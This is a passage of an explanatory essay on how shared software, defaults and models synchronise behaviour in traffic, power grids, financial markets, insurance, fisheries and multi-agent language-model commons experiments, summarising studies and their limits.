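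Data from New York help explain how so few diverted trips can make a measurable difference. Since January 2025, most drivers have paid $9 to enter central Manhattan during the day. Using Google Maps data, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* that the toll raised speeds there by 11%. Speeds also rose outside the toll zone, especially on roads that drivers often use to reach it. The researchers, some of whom also worked on Google's rerouting experiment, conclude that slightly reducing traffic on congested roads can greatly increase speeds.

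Because of the same steep relationship, a road near capacity can slow down sharply when an app mistakenly sends it a few more cars. Rerouting also leaves the number of cars unchanged, whereas a toll can discourage some people from driving. Once the alternative roads are as full as the main one, an app that only changes routes can no longer direct drivers to a better one.

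## What has synchronised automation done to power grids and financial markets?

Electricity networks, like other large systems, rely on their customers' demands not all peaking at once. Engineers measure how far the peaks are spread out with the diversity factor:

diversity factor = sum of the homes' individual peaks ÷ peak of their combined demand

Suppose ten homes share a street's cable. Each uses 1 kilowatt (kW) all morning, plus 8 kW for the half-hour when its heater runs. Each home peaks at 9 kW, so the ten peaks add up to 90 kW, but the load on the cable depends on how many heaters run at the same time.

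| Heaters running at once | Combined peak | Diversity factor |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 26 kW | 3.5 |
| Five | 50 kW | 1.8 |
| All ten | 90 kW | 1 |

The homes use the same amount of energy in every row. A 30 kW cable is big enough if the heaters run in pairs, but would carry three times its limit if they all started together. New software can therefore use up a network's spare capacity even if nobody buys a new appliance.

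### Thermostats with the same schedule

Smart thermostats can turn the heating down at night and up again before people get out of bed. *Unintended consequences of smart thermostats in the transition to electrified heating* (2022), by the Cornell University engineers Lee and Zhang, examines how people use them, based on data that owners of Ecobee thermostats agreed to share. Most owners kept the factory settings, according to the IoT M2M Council's *Smart thermostats strain electricity grids*. By default the heating comes on before dawn, so it starts at about the same time across whole neighbourhoods and regions, as Nanowerk's *Smart thermostats inadvertently strain electric power grids* (2022) explains. Demand peaks at 6:05 if the heating in hundreds of homes is set to come on at 6:00.

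The cold night makes this worse. Heaters that hold a steady temperature switch on and off all night, at different times in different homes. But once the houses have cooled, every heater has to run continuously until its house is warm again.

The same schedule can therefore save energy and strain the grid. Owners in the study cut their energy use by 5% to 8%, when they could have cut it by 25% to 30%. But the schedules raised peak demand by nearly 50%, according to Slashdot's *Smart Thermostats Inadvertently Strain Electric Power Grids* (2022), which describes the paper. In a New York winter, that peak comes about an hour before daylight, when solar panels produce nothing.

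Few homes have heat pumps yet, so the 50% figure doesn't mean that thermostats have already overloaded the grid. "I'm not saying we have this problem right now," Zhang told Utility Dive. The shared schedules are real, but the electricity peak presumably mostly reflects what they would cause if these homes heated with electricity.

The homes behave alike, even without a clever optimiser, because a manufacturer had to choose some default time and most owners never changed it. That should make the pattern easy to fix, since few people would notice if their heating started at 5:40 instead of 6:00.

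### A million cars and one cheap hour

Electric cars can start charging simultaneously even without a shared default, because their chargers all follow the same tariff. Suppose a cheap night rate starts at half past midnight and a million owners have set their chargers to wait for it. A typical British home charger draws about 7 kW, so demand would jump within seconds by about 7 GW, the output of several large power stations.

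To prevent such jumps, Britain's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require chargers to wait for a random time before they start, stop or change their rate of charging. The charger generates a new delay each time, to the nearest second. The maximum delay is 600 seconds by default, but every charger must support delays of up to 1,800 seconds and allow the maximum to be changed remotely.

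The delay doesn't apply if:

- the owner or user has overridden it;
- something else has already applied an equivalent random delay;
- the charger is providing a service that helps balance the grid.

With a maximum delay of ten minutes, the million cars would add about 12 megawatts each second instead of 7 gigawatts at once. With a maximum of thirty minutes, they would add about 4 megawatts each second. This gives power stations and batteries time to respond. Under the ten-minute maximum, the owner waits five minutes on average, and usually pays nothing extra if the cheap period is longer than the charge. The delay also applies when charging stops, which matters because a sudden fall in demand can upset the grid too.

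But the delay does very little for the cable in the street. If ten cars each need three hours of charging and start within ten minutes of each other, all ten charge together for at least two hours and fifty minutes. Suppose that every charge lasts *D* hours and that many cars start evenly over *W* hours. The largest share of cars charging at once is

*D*/*W* if *W* is longer than *D*, and 100% otherwise.

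Halving the peak from three-hour charges would therefore require spreading the starts over six hours. A seven-hour cheap period leaves only four hours of possible start times, since every car must finish before the price rises, and spreading the starts across all four would lower the peak by a quarter. The same formula applies to the thermostats, so moving some start times by ten minutes would barely lower the peak if the houses take an hour to warm up.

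The rule has been in force since 30 June 2022, according to the government's guidance on the regulations (2022), but measurements of its effect on demand seem to be lacking. The case for it rests on arithmetic, which makes a convincing case that the rule helps with the sudden jump in demand but suggests it does little about local overload. A system that takes account of the other cars on the street could do more. The regulations also require chargers to be able to change when or how fast they charge in response to outside signals, so the necessary equipment is already in place.

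### Selling into a crowded market

Financial markets also have a limited capacity, called liquidity, to absorb sales without a large change in price. Much of it comes from market makers, traders who buy from people in a hurry to sell and hold the shares until other buyers arrive. Market makers have limited money and can bear only limited losses, so, like a power cable, they can serve many customers as long as those customers don't all turn up together.

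From Monday 6 August to Thursday 9 August 2007, some of the most successful hedge funds in history reported record losses. Most of these funds chose shares by computer. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2008) cites press reports that one Highbridge fund was down 18% for the month by 8 August and that a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week.

These funds were supposed to be safe from a general fall in share prices. They bought shares that their models rated highly and sold short those rated poorly, which means borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. If the whole market falls, gains on the second group roughly offset losses on the first. But this doesn't protect a fund when others with similar holdings close their positions. They sell the shares it owns and buy back the ones it has sold short, which pushes the first group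 down and the second up, so the fund loses on both.

Borrowing can turn such losses into further sales. In a simplified example, a fund has 20 million of its own money and borrows 80 million to buy shares worth 100 million, five times its own money. If the shares fall by 4%, the fund loses 4 million, which leaves it with 96 million in shares and only 16 million of its own money. To get back to five times its own money, it has to sell 16 million in shares and keep 80 million. If ten such funds own the same shares, each has to sell 16 million at the same time, which lowers the price again.

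Khandani and Lo reconstruct the episode as follows:

1. In July, shares that looked cheap relative to their companies' assets, profits or cash flow steadily did worse than expensive ones. This suggests that one or more large funds had already started to close their positions.
2. On 1 August, there was a short burst of such selling between 10:45 and 11:30 in the morning.
3. On 6 August, a longer burst began when the market opened and lasted until 1 p.m. It started with financial companies.
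4. Other funds lost money on similar holdings and sold to reduce their borrowing, which caused more losses and more sales.
5. From 8 August, market makers appear to have withdrawn some of their money, so there was less liquidity just when the funds needed more.
6. On 10 August, prices rebounded strongly.

The rebound suggests an overload, because prices would probably have stayed low if the funds had been selling in response to bad news about the companies. Funds that could hold on until Friday recovered part of their losses, unlike those that had sold on Wednesday. Khandani and Lo also found that a simulated market maker did better that week the longer it could hold its shares.

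The losses are well documented, but the explanation is less certain. Funds keep their holdings secret, so Khandani and Lo couldn't observe who sold what. Instead, they simulated typical portfolios of shares in the 1,500 companies in a broad US share index and used records of about 805 million trades between July and September. The simulated market maker lost money in the week of 6 August but made money before and after, which they take as evidence that market makers withdrew. They call their hypotheses "speculative, tentative, and based solely on indirect evidence".

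If they are right, the funds didn't need to share any software. The five measures in the simulated portfolios, such as the ratio of a company's book value to its share price, came from published academic research, and anyone who tested them on the same historical prices would find that they had worked. Because the funds shared this information, and borrowing gave them the same reason to sell quickly, a rule that each fund must write its own code would have achieved little.

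According to a bank analyst whom Khandani and Lo quote, the funds' risk models made the same omission, understating the danger because they didn't allow for such funds becoming "our own asset class, creating our own contagion". Like a driver who looks up typical traffic on a side road, a fund could check how the shares it held had behaved in the past, but that record didn't show how many other funds would try to get out at the same time. The original trigger probably came from elsewhere, perhaps a lender demanding cash from a firm that had lost money on mortgages, so even a fund with a sound view of every company it owned could have lost money.

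### Insurers who use the same risk model

Insurers face a similar problem, but the software they share is easier to identify. They use models that estimate the worst likely losses to decide how many homes they can insure against hurricanes or earthquakes, and most buy these models from vendors. *A simulation of the insurance industry* (Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer, 2019) cites a survey of insurers in Bermuda in which three vendors practically controlled the market. The share of firms that relied on a single vendor rose from 39% in 2011 to 59% in 2017.

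The firms became more alike, but by less than that trend suggests. Many had previously used the same two vendors, and firms that average the same two models are about as similar as firms that both use the same single model. Based on the survey's figures, two randomly chosen firms had a 29% chance of using exactly the same set of vendors in 2011 and a 36% chance in 2017.

Insurers can also be exposed to the same disaster without sharing a model. In 1693 a French fleet attacked about 400 Dutch and English merchant ships that were travelling together for protection, and 33 underwriters went bankrupt. Travelling together made each ship safer on most days, but it also meant that one attack could hit them all.

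To isolate the effect of shared models, Heinrich and colleagues simulated an industry that insures 20,000 properties in four regions. Catastrophes strike each region at random. Every risk model underestimates the losses in one region and overestimates them in the other three, so all the models are equally good. Each firm uses one model and holds twice the capital it needs, by that model's estimate, to survive a once-in-200-years catastrophe. Firms can also buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers.

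The researchers compared industries with one, two, three or four models, divided equally among the firms. They ran each version 400 times, with the same catastrophes on the same dates. The table shows how many events bankrupted more than a tenth of the firms.

| Models in use | Standard | No reinsurance | Half the safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4,212 | 4,385 | 22,486 |
| Two | 3,013 | 2,453 | 16,137 |
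| Three | 1,981 | 1,686 | 12,419 |
| Four | 1,561 | 1,229 | 10,323 |

In the standard version, four models led to 63% fewer mass bankruptcies than one, though the total number of bankruptcy events hardly changed. For example, suppose 100 insurers face one severe catastrophe in each of four regions, and an insurer fails only if its model underestimated the risk in that region. If all the insurers use the same model, which underestimates one region, all 100 fail in that catastrophe and none fail in the other three. If they are split evenly among four models, each of which underestimates a different region, 25 fail in each catastrophe. The average is 25 per catastrophe either way, but with four models 75 insurers are always left to pay claims and sell new policies.

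Diversity had other benefits too. About 50% more properties went uninsured with one model than with four, since firms that share a view of the risks tend to turn down the same customers. The market had around 52 insurers on average with one model, compared with 68 with four.

A bigger safety margin protected the industry even more than diversity did. When all firms used the same model but kept the standard margin, there were 4,212 mass bankruptcies, fewer than half as many as when firms used four models and half the margin. Raising the margin is like adding capacity to a cable instead of spreading the demand, but capital held in reserve can't back new policies.

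Reinsurance slightly reduced mass bankruptcies when all firms used one risk model, but raised them by roughly 20% to 25% when several models were in use, because an insurer that relies on a bankrupt reinsurer may fail as well. Firms with different risk models can still depend on the same few reinsurers to pay them.

Heinrich and colleagues describe their simulation as "an entirely hypothetical world", and its design favours diversity because they built each additional model to make its mistake in a different region. Real vendors all study the same history of hurricanes and may all underestimate the same coast. If they do, buying from four of them would protect the industry no better than buying from one. An insurer, MS Amlin, paid for the research. The result is still useful because it shows that a regulator who requires a good model at every firm can make the industry more fragile if every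 firm ends up with the same one.

### Do AI models make investors trade alike?

Several official bodies now worry that generative AI will synchronise ordinary investors' trades. In July 2025, economists at the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund, warned that AI-guided trading by private investors could lead to herd behaviour and liquidity crises, according to Paperjam's *How GenAI could trigger the next financial crisis* (2025). The CFA Institute's *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis* (2026) predicts that markets will absorb information faster, but says they may also become more crowded and more vulnerable to failures in shared models. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, issued a similar warning in 2024, as did the Bank of England in 2025.

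Such warnings describe how harm could occur, usually under certain conditions. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026), which models the problem mathematically, limits its warning to markets where many firms use AI, their models are very similar and trades feed back strongly into prices. In other markets, according to the paper, AI can improve prices and lower costs. The paper also cites a survey in which about 91% of hedge funds used AI tools or planned to, but that figure doesn't show whether the tools make any trading decisions, let alone the same ones.

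*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) measures ChatGPT's effect on trading using 21 complete ChatGPT outages that occurred while US stock markets were open in 2023 and 2024. The study compares trading in 2,340 companies' shares during each outage with trading at the same time of day on the previous five trading days.

| Measure | Change while ChatGPT was down |
|---|---|
| Trading volume of private investors | −5.6% |
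| Gap between buying and selling prices actually paid | −4.4% |
| Volatility specific to one company | −12.1% |
| Volatility common to the whole market | −27.5% |

Share prices also moved together less during outages. A single common pattern explained 11.4% of the variation in five-minute returns, compared with 17.0% at other times. The results for trading volume held after excluding days with company news or major economic announcements. The study concludes that ChatGPT makes investors' views more alike, so their mistakes now add up instead of cancelling out.

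One possible mechanism resembles the loss of an anticrowd in the minority game. Private investors tend to sell shares that have risen overnight and buy those that have fallen, which provides liquidity to other traders. This tendency was several times stronger during the ChatGPT outages. If ChatGPT normally draws investors' attention to the same news, it may discourage them from trading against the latest price change.

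There are reasons for caution, though. Correlated decisions should make total demand swing more widely, as in the formula at the start, but the balance between private investors' purchases and sales was steadier when ChatGPT was available, and the size of the imbalance did not clearly change. The 27.5% drop in market-wide volatility is also surprisingly large to accompany a 5.6% drop in private investors' trading. The more than 1.5 million observations all come from the same 21 outages, so a few unusually calm afternoons could strongly affect the market-wide figures.

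Lower volatility could also have a harmless explanation. The paper by He cites earlier research in which AI tools helped investors trade on better information, so prices may move more when ChatGPT is working because they reflect news faster. To try to rule this out, the study checks whether price changes after heavy selling later reversed, as they would after an overreaction. They did, but most of these estimates pass only a lenient statistical test. The study gives some empirical evidence of a shared effect on liquidity and volatility, but it has no records of individual accounts or of what anybody asked ChatGPT, so it can't show that investors received the same advice.

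Hansen and Lee (2025), writing for the US Federal Reserve, repeated classic studies of herding with language models in place of human investors. The models relied mainly on their own private information and copied market trends less than people did, although they could be led to herd when told to maximise profit. This suggests that AI traders may be less likely than people to cause bubbles by copying each other. But traders can also act alike without watching each other if their models interpret the same announcement in the same way. The experiments mostly excluded this risk because they gave each agent separate private information.

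### What happens when trading bots lose their AI?

In cryptocurrency markets, language models seem to affect trading mainly through the programs they help to write. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, collected records of 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers and compared them with public records of automated trading on the Ethereum and Base networks. The number of Ethereum traders releasing a new trading program fell by about a third on the day of an eight-hour disruption at a major provider, was similarly low two days later, and then recovered.

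Programs already in operation kept running during outages. The number of trades on Base stayed at its usual level, with a margin of error of about 2%. Arbitrage bots, which profit from price differences between exchanges, didn't slow down on either network. They have to act within milliseconds, whereas a language model takes several seconds to answer. Wu did find fewer forced sales of borrowers' collateral on Ethereum during outages and could not explain why, but the timing didn't fit a simple failure of the bots.

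So a provider's outage would probably not stop this market. Whether the programs behave alike is harder to tell. Two traders who asked the same model for code may run bots with the same flaw, and Wu's comparison wouldn't detect it because those bots would keep running through an outage. Trading is also still unevenly spread, even though code is cheap. The number of addresses active in arbitrage quadrupled between late 2024 and late 2026, but the top fifty still made two thirds of the trades that Wu identified.

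When language models make the trading decisions, counting the models in use can be misleading. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) simulated markets with fifteen agents, five each from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families of small open models. All the agents read the same company announcement, and each could buy, sell or do nothing.

In one experiment, the company announced layoffs. Mistral agents took 14% of their opportunities to trade when the announcement gave only the facts, and 75% when it also explained what the layoffs might mean. Their share of all orders rose from 17.5% to 57.4%, although they made up a third of the agents both times. Across 30 matched markets, the balance went from 54 more sales than purchases to 55 more purchases than sales.

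Another announcement, about issuing new shares to raise money, also changed which models traded, but their reactions offset each other. Sales exceeded purchases by 29 with one wording and by 26 with the other. Gemini and Haiku agents would have balanced each other in much the same way at the two servers. In markets with a single model family, Mistral agents only bought after this announcement and Qwen agents only sold. In the mixed markets, trading was entirely one-sided in 4 of 30 cases.

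In a further test, Li and Bandyopadhyay wrote announcements of six new events and added one favourable and one unfavourable comment to the same facts. The comments changed an average of 21% of trading decisions across model families, or 14% in a second, reworded set. Every family traded less on average. Net purchases fell for all six events in both sets, so the same news pushed the market in the same direction even though the models differed.

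The models are small, and the researchers supplied so much liquidity that prices could barely move, so the experiments provide little evidence about crashes. They do reveal a weakness in policies that measure diversity by the number of AI providers, because a model that stays out of the market does not balance the ones that trade. The companies and news services that write the announcements can change which models trade, even if no investor switches provider.

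## Does a mix of harvesting rules save a resource that can run out?

A fish stock may need years to recover from overfishing, whereas a jammed road clears after the rush hour and share prices can rebound once funds stop selling. Lowering the peak in demand therefore isn't enough to protect the fish. Fish, forests and pastures regrow at a rate that depends on how much of them is left, but the resources in Das's knapsack model never regrew.

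### How much a stock can supply

Biologists usually start from logistic growth. If *s* is the stock, *K* is the most that its habitat can support, and *r* is the growth rate when the stock is small, then

yearly regrowth = *r* × *s* × (1 − *s*/*K*).

Regrowth is fastest when the stock is half of *K*, because a small stock produces few young and a crowded one runs short of food. The table shows an invented fishing ground with *K* = 1,000 tonnes and *r* = 0.4.

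| Stock (tonnes) | Yearly regrowth (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 |
| 900 | 36 |
| 700 | 84 |
| 500 | 100 |
| 300 | 84 |
| 100 | 36 |

The most a fleet can take from this ground every year, its largest sustainable yield, is therefore 100 tonnes. If a fleet starts with a full ground and takes 120 tonnes a year, half the fish are left after twelve years and the stock is falling by only 20 tonnes a year, so the danger is easy to miss. From then on, regrowth shrinks along with the stock, and the ground is empty in the 26th year.

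If half the fleet had used nets and the other half lines, each taking 60 tonnes, the ground would still have emptied in the 26th year. Mixing methods helps only if they catch different fish, in which case the boats are using two stocks. *Role Differentiation in a Coupled Resource Ecology under Multi-Level Selection* (2026) describes the same limit in earlier simulations, where foragers evolved different ways of foraging but all drew on the same resource and remained vulnerable to the tragedy of the commons.

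Restraint by some users similarly protects a resource only up to a point. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (2026) models one responsible population that restores a resource and several greedy ones that consume it. Collapse becomes a stable outcome once the greedy populations together consume the resource faster than the responsible one can restore it.

### Boats that follow and boats that explore

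Diversity can help more when there are several stocks and nobody knows where they all are. Allen and McGlade (1987) modelled the groundfish fisheries of Nova Scotia and concluded that the fishery needed some fishermen who searched at random. In an earlier paper, they called this kind of searching "discovery" and fishing known stocks "exploitation". Cabral, Geronimo and colleagues (2010) simulated both approaches in *Effect of variable fishing strategy on fisheries under changing effort and pressure*. Their "Cartesian" boats follow the boats with the highest catches, while their "stochasts" fish at random sites or at the least exploited ones.

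A fleet of only followers can fail even when there are plenty of fish. Suppose there are five grounds like the one above, but the boats know only one. They take 120 tonnes a year from it until it is empty, and then the fishery closes, even though there are four full grounds nearby. An explorer will often come home with a poor catch, but it may find another ground while the first can still recover.

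What happens next depends on the total catch. The five grounds together can supply at most 500 tonnes a year.

| Yearly catch | Boats empty one ground at a time | Boats spread evenly over all five |
|---|---|---|
| 120 tonnes | The first ground is empty in year 26 | Every ground stays about 94% full |
| 600 tonnes | All five are empty in year 10 | All five are empty in year 26 |

Spreading out saves every ground when the catch is 120 tonnes. At 600 tonnes the fish still disappear, but sixteen years later, which may matter a lot to the people who live from fishing. If the boats spread out only after emptying the ground they know, exploration leads them to the next stock to exhaust. Allen and McGlade find that random search keeps a fishery alive, but this means that the industry survives, not necessarily the fish in any one place.

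In the same models, fishermen's reactions turned small natural fluctuations into large, nearly cyclical swings in catch and profit, in a system that would otherwise have settled down. Presumably good years attract boats that are still there when the fish become scarce.

Real fleets contain both types. Susan Pinker's *When Taking Risks Is the Best Strategy* describes a study that followed longline boats in the Gulf of Mexico for two and a half years. Some captains kept returning to a few places while others consistently tried a wider range, so the difference reflects lasting habits and not just reactions to a bad week.

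### The tragedy of the optimizer

Fish also move between grounds, which can help an overfished ground recover. Holstein, Wiedermann and Kurths (2021), in *Optimization of coupling and global collapse in diffusively coupled socio-ecological resource exploitation*, asked how much movement is best. Their model has 400 stocks, which can be thought of as lakes, each fished by one agent. Channels connect each lake to about 20 others, and fish drift from fuller lakes to emptier ones.

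An agent's catch is the stock multiplied by the agent's effort, which is either 0.5 or 1.5. Each lake has a capacity of 1 and a growth rate of 1. In an isolated lake, an effort of 0.5 leaves the stock at half of capacity and gives the largest sustainable yield, 0.25. An effort of 1.5 reduces the stock to zero.

When the agents never changed their fishing effort, a little drift of fish between lakes rescued some of the overfished lakes, because fish arrived from neighbours who took less. Too much drift depleted the careful agents' lakes as well. The number of depleted lakes, averaged over all possible shares of careful agents, was lowest at a drift rate of about 0.025.

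Holstein and colleagues then let the agents learn. Half the agents started at each of the two effort levels. From time to time, an agent compared its current catch with that of a randomly chosen acquaintance. The more the acquaintance's catch exceeded its own, the more likely the agent was to copy the acquaintance's effort level.

Without drift, the result depended on how often the agents made these comparisons. An overfisher starts with three times the catch of a careful agent. From the equations, we calculate that the two catches are equal after about 1.6 units of time, when the overfished lake is down to about a fifth of its capacity. One unit is the time a small, unfished stock would take to grow about 2.7-fold. Agents who compare early therefore see an overfisher doing well, while those who compare late see an empty lake. Everyone ended up fishing carefully when the average gap between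 comparisons was longer than about one unit, and overfishing when it was shorter.

Drift hides the damage from overfishing because fish from the careful agents' lakes keep refilling the overfished ones. The stocks become similar, and the overfisher keeps catching more. Above a drift rate of about 0.0225, the agents tended to end up overfishing however rarely they compared catches, which left no careful neighbours to refill the lakes. Almost exactly the same rate had protected the most lakes when no agents learned. The two rates also nearly matched when the researchers changed the number of channels.

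Holstein and colleagues call this the "tragedy of the optimizer". The optimizer is a manager who tunes the connections between stocks to protect them and assumes that people won't change their behaviour in response.

The initial mix of careful agents and overfishers helped only while the lakes were mostly separate. If 400 agents each fish a separate lake and half of them overfish, 200 lakes stay half full. If the same agents share a single lake, their average effort is 1 and the stock falls to zero. With 60% careful agents, the average effort is 0.9 and the shared lake stays a tenth full, as it would if every agent fished with an effort of 0.9.

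The model makes some pessimistic assumptions. Agents look only at today's catch and can't see that a neighbour's lake is emptying. They choose between two levels of effort, can't move to another lake and never invent new methods, so copying always ends in uniformity. The longest average gap between comparisons that the researchers tried was 2.5 units, and slower learners might still have been saved. But the basic problem is realistic, because people who copy whoever is doing best this year can't tell which methods will still work in ten years.

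### Taking turns

*Anonymous monitoring enables turn-taking and sustainability in collective resource governance* (Itao and Kaneko, 2025) finds that diversity helps even with a single shared stock. Groups of players share a resource that grows logistically. At each step, each player either takes a fixed fraction of it or waits. Players know how much of the resource is left, their own wealth and the group's average wealth, but not what any other individual does. A player's wealth shrinks by a quarter at each step unless they harvest.

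Each player's rule has two numbers, which set how strongly the player reacts to their own wealth and to the group's average. Successful players leave more offspring, who inherit the rule with small random changes. Over 3,000 generations, the players evolved to wait when rich and harvest when their wealth was below average.

This also punishes cheats. If one player harvests constantly, the average rises and the others fall below it, so they harvest more. The resource shrinks, and the cheat loses along with everyone else. After a single accidental harvest, a group of five returned to its old rhythm within 15 steps.

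Players with identical rules can take turns, because small differences in wealth are enough to separate them. But five identical players form at most two clusters, for instance three players who harvest while the other two wait, and the larger cluster exploits the smaller one. If the players' rules differ moderately, some players occasionally switch clusters, so the majority and minority change places. If the rules differ greatly, the group becomes less efficient again, because some players harvest much more often than others.

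The table compares one group of two fixed clusters with three groups whose members switched. Total wealth is scaled so that 1 corresponds to the largest sustainable yield. The last column is our own calculation of what a group would earn if it took the same average fraction of the resource at every step.

| Group | Share of steps in which a player harvests | Total wealth | Total wealth with steady harvesting |
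|---|---|---|---|
| Two fixed clusters | 50.0% | 0.543 | 0.60 |
| Switching, example 1 | 49.2% | 0.609 | 0.65 |
| Switching, example 2 | 48.6% | 0.656 | 0.69 |
| Switching, example 3 | 48.2% | 0.680 | 0.72 |

The groups that switched did better mainly because they harvested slightly less. Total wealth rises by 0.137 from the first row to the last, and steady harvesting at the same two rates would account for 0.122 of that. The best rate would be 37%, so all four groups were still overharvesting. Diversity mattered because a player could only take a full portion or nothing, and switching let the group adjust its total in smaller steps. If players could take smaller portions, a uniform rule should do at least as well.

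This restraint evolved much less easily in large groups. It spreads only if groups that conserve their resource outcompete groups that don't, and the number of competing groups needed rises about tenfold for every ten players added to each group. With 30 players per group, almost 1,000 competing groups would be needed, but about 160 were enough when groups started small and grew gradually.

### Moving on after a failure

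Users with several resources to choose from can also spread out by following a simple rule, without knowing how many other users there are or where they go. In *Self-organization of common good usage and an application to Internet services* (Pires, Mancuso and colleagues, 2025), each user picks a resource at random, stays with it until an attempt to use it fails, and then moves to another at random. Game theorists call this "win-stay, lose-shift".

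Users leave a crowded resource faster because more of their attempts fail. The number of users at each resource stops changing when every resource loses the same number of users per hour. For example, 600 users who fail 2% of the time produce as many departures as 300 users who fail 4% of the time. This 600-to-300 split is better than an even one if the first resource is larger, but the smaller resource is still too crowded.

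To correct this, Pires and colleagues let users learn how many failures to tolerate at each resource before leaving. They simulated 1,000 phone users who sent requests to three servers of different sizes. With demand at 75% of total capacity, about 2.7% of requests failed, within 4% of the rate expected if all three servers were equally reliable.

Not every user has to learn. Suppose the ideal split of 1,000 users across three servers is 200, 300 and 500. If 600 users don't discriminate between servers, they spread evenly, 200 to each. The other 400 can then avoid the smallest server and divide themselves 100 and 300 between the other two. This mixed population reaches the ideal split because it has enough selective users to make up for the rest. With fewer than 400, the smallest server would remain too crowded.

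Pires and colleagues suggest that the rule could also prevent overuse of fishing grounds and pastures. That is doubtful for stocks that run down, because in their model the quality of a resource depends only on how many people are using it now. A server works normally again soon after the crowd leaves, but a fishing boat that stays until its catches fail has already helped to deplete the ground. Spreading users out also doesn't add capacity. When demand on the servers was 25% above capacity, at least 20% of requests failed, whether or not the users had learned. A fleet that takes 600 tonnes a year from the five fishing grounds would move from one declining stock to another.

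### Language models at the lake

GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether language-model agents can manage a common resource. In its best-known version, five agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish. Every month they privately choose their catches, see what everyone took and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to a maximum of 100 tons. The game lasts 12 months unless the lake collapses, which happens if fewer than 5 tons are left. The agents can take 50 tons a month, or 10 tons each, from a full lake indefinitely.

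GovSim began as a test of uniform groups, because all five of its agents run on the same model. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of models sustained the resource, and most failures came from poor reasoning about long-term consequences. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated some of the tests. Groups of GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3 lasted all 12 months, while groups of smaller models usually emptied the lake within one or two months.

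Five copies of GPT-4o-mini caught 20 tons of fish each in the first month and left none. When Curvo and colleagues told them how much the group could catch without shrinking the stock, and what would happen if everyone exceeded that amount, the copies lasted the full year and took the largest possible catch. Acting alike did no harm once the copies shared a good rule. Yuan and colleagues, whose method had helped copies to divide up balls, give an example in which five copies each chose to catch 10 tons in the first month before anyone had proposed that amount. The fishing copies all needed to do the same thing, unlike the copies choosing charging points.

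How the task is described also matters. Curvo and colleagues replaced the lake with a shared house that fills with rubbish, but kept the underlying mathematics the same. Most of the models that had failed at fishing now succeeded, including GPT-4o-mini, and some agents discussed taking turns.

### Do mixed teams do better than uniform ones?

Few studies have compared uniform and mixed teams sharing a resource that can run out, and some deliberately avoid mixing. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for instance, uses one model per team so that differences in ability don't create leaders or exploiters.

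Curvo and colleagues did make the comparison, with DeepSeek-V3 as the careful model and GPT-4o-mini as the overfisher. The last column of the table shows the expected catch if mixing made no difference, which is the average of the two uniform teams' catches, weighted by the number of agents of each kind.

| DeepSeek agents | GPT-4o-mini agents | Months survived | Catch per agent (tons) | Expected from uniform teams (tons) |
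|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 12 | 119 | – |
| 4 | 1 | 12 | 96 | 100 |
| 3 | 2 | 6.3 | 43 | 80 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.0 | 24 | 60 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.3 | 24 | 40 |
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 20 | – |

One overfisher among four careful agents did no lasting harm, and the lake survived in every run. Mixed teams with two or more overfishers caught far less than the average of the uniform teams. It would have been better for both the fish and the catch to put the overfishers together and let them ruin one lake. The pattern is clear, although there were only about three runs per team.

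The GPT-4o-mini agents cut their catches after the others explained the problem, but by then they had already fished for a month. One agent that had taken 20 tons promised to take 10 from then on, which is sustainable only if the lake is full. If one agent takes 20 tons and the other four take 10 each, 40 tons are left, and they regrow to 80. If everyone then takes 10 tons a month, the lake is empty in the fourth month. To refill it by the next month, the five agents would have to take only 6 tons each. The careful DeepSeek agents did cut their catches when necessary. A team of four GPT-4 Turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini lasted only 3.7 months on average, about as long as it would have if everyone had taken 10 tons a month after the first month.

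Much stronger models have since failed at a harder version of the problem. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) placed teams of five agents in an orchard where picked apples regrow only if other apples remain nearby, as in the apple game of Perolat and colleagues. The agents couldn't talk and had to discover which colours and stages of ripeness gave the best rewards and the fastest regrowth. They played each orchard five times and kept notes in between.

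Guo and colleagues tested uniform teams of eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, and a mixed team of five different models. Every team eventually exhausted the orchard, even the Opus team, which earned the most of the uniform teams and whose notes explicitly discussed the dilemma.

In a second game, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. One cooperative agent in the mixed team kept the river clean enough for everyone, to its own disadvantage. In the orchard, one cooperative agent couldn't prevent depletion. An agent can make up for others who don't clean by cleaning more, but if it leaves an apple on the tree, another agent can pick it.

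### When successful users set the example

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied larger groups. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies as short programs, some for a user who cares about the group and some for a selfish one. In each of 20 rounds, each player takes either a restrained share of the stock or twice that. The stock regrows completely if everyone takes the restrained share, which uses half of it, but runs out in the first round if everyone takes double.

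Under the game's equations, if a constant share *c* of the players holds back, a small stock is multiplied by 1.5*c* each round. The stock therefore recovers only if more than two thirds of the players hold back, whichever programs they use to decide.

Gemini's programs did well in groups of four with any mix of selfish and group-minded programs. In groups of 64, they achieved only half of the possible benefit even when all of them were group-minded. Claude's and GPT's group-minded programs worked at every group size, but the outcome got worse as selfish programs replaced them.

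Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could copy the model and attitude of someone earning more. Users in groups of four ended up with 91% of the possible benefit. By chance, some of these groups consisted entirely of group-minded users, who did so well that others copied them. This hardly ever happened in groups of 64, so selfish programs took over and users got only 15% of the possible benefit.

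| Group size | Claude users | Gemini users | GPT users | Group-minded users | Share of possible benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 84% | 8% | 56% | 91% |
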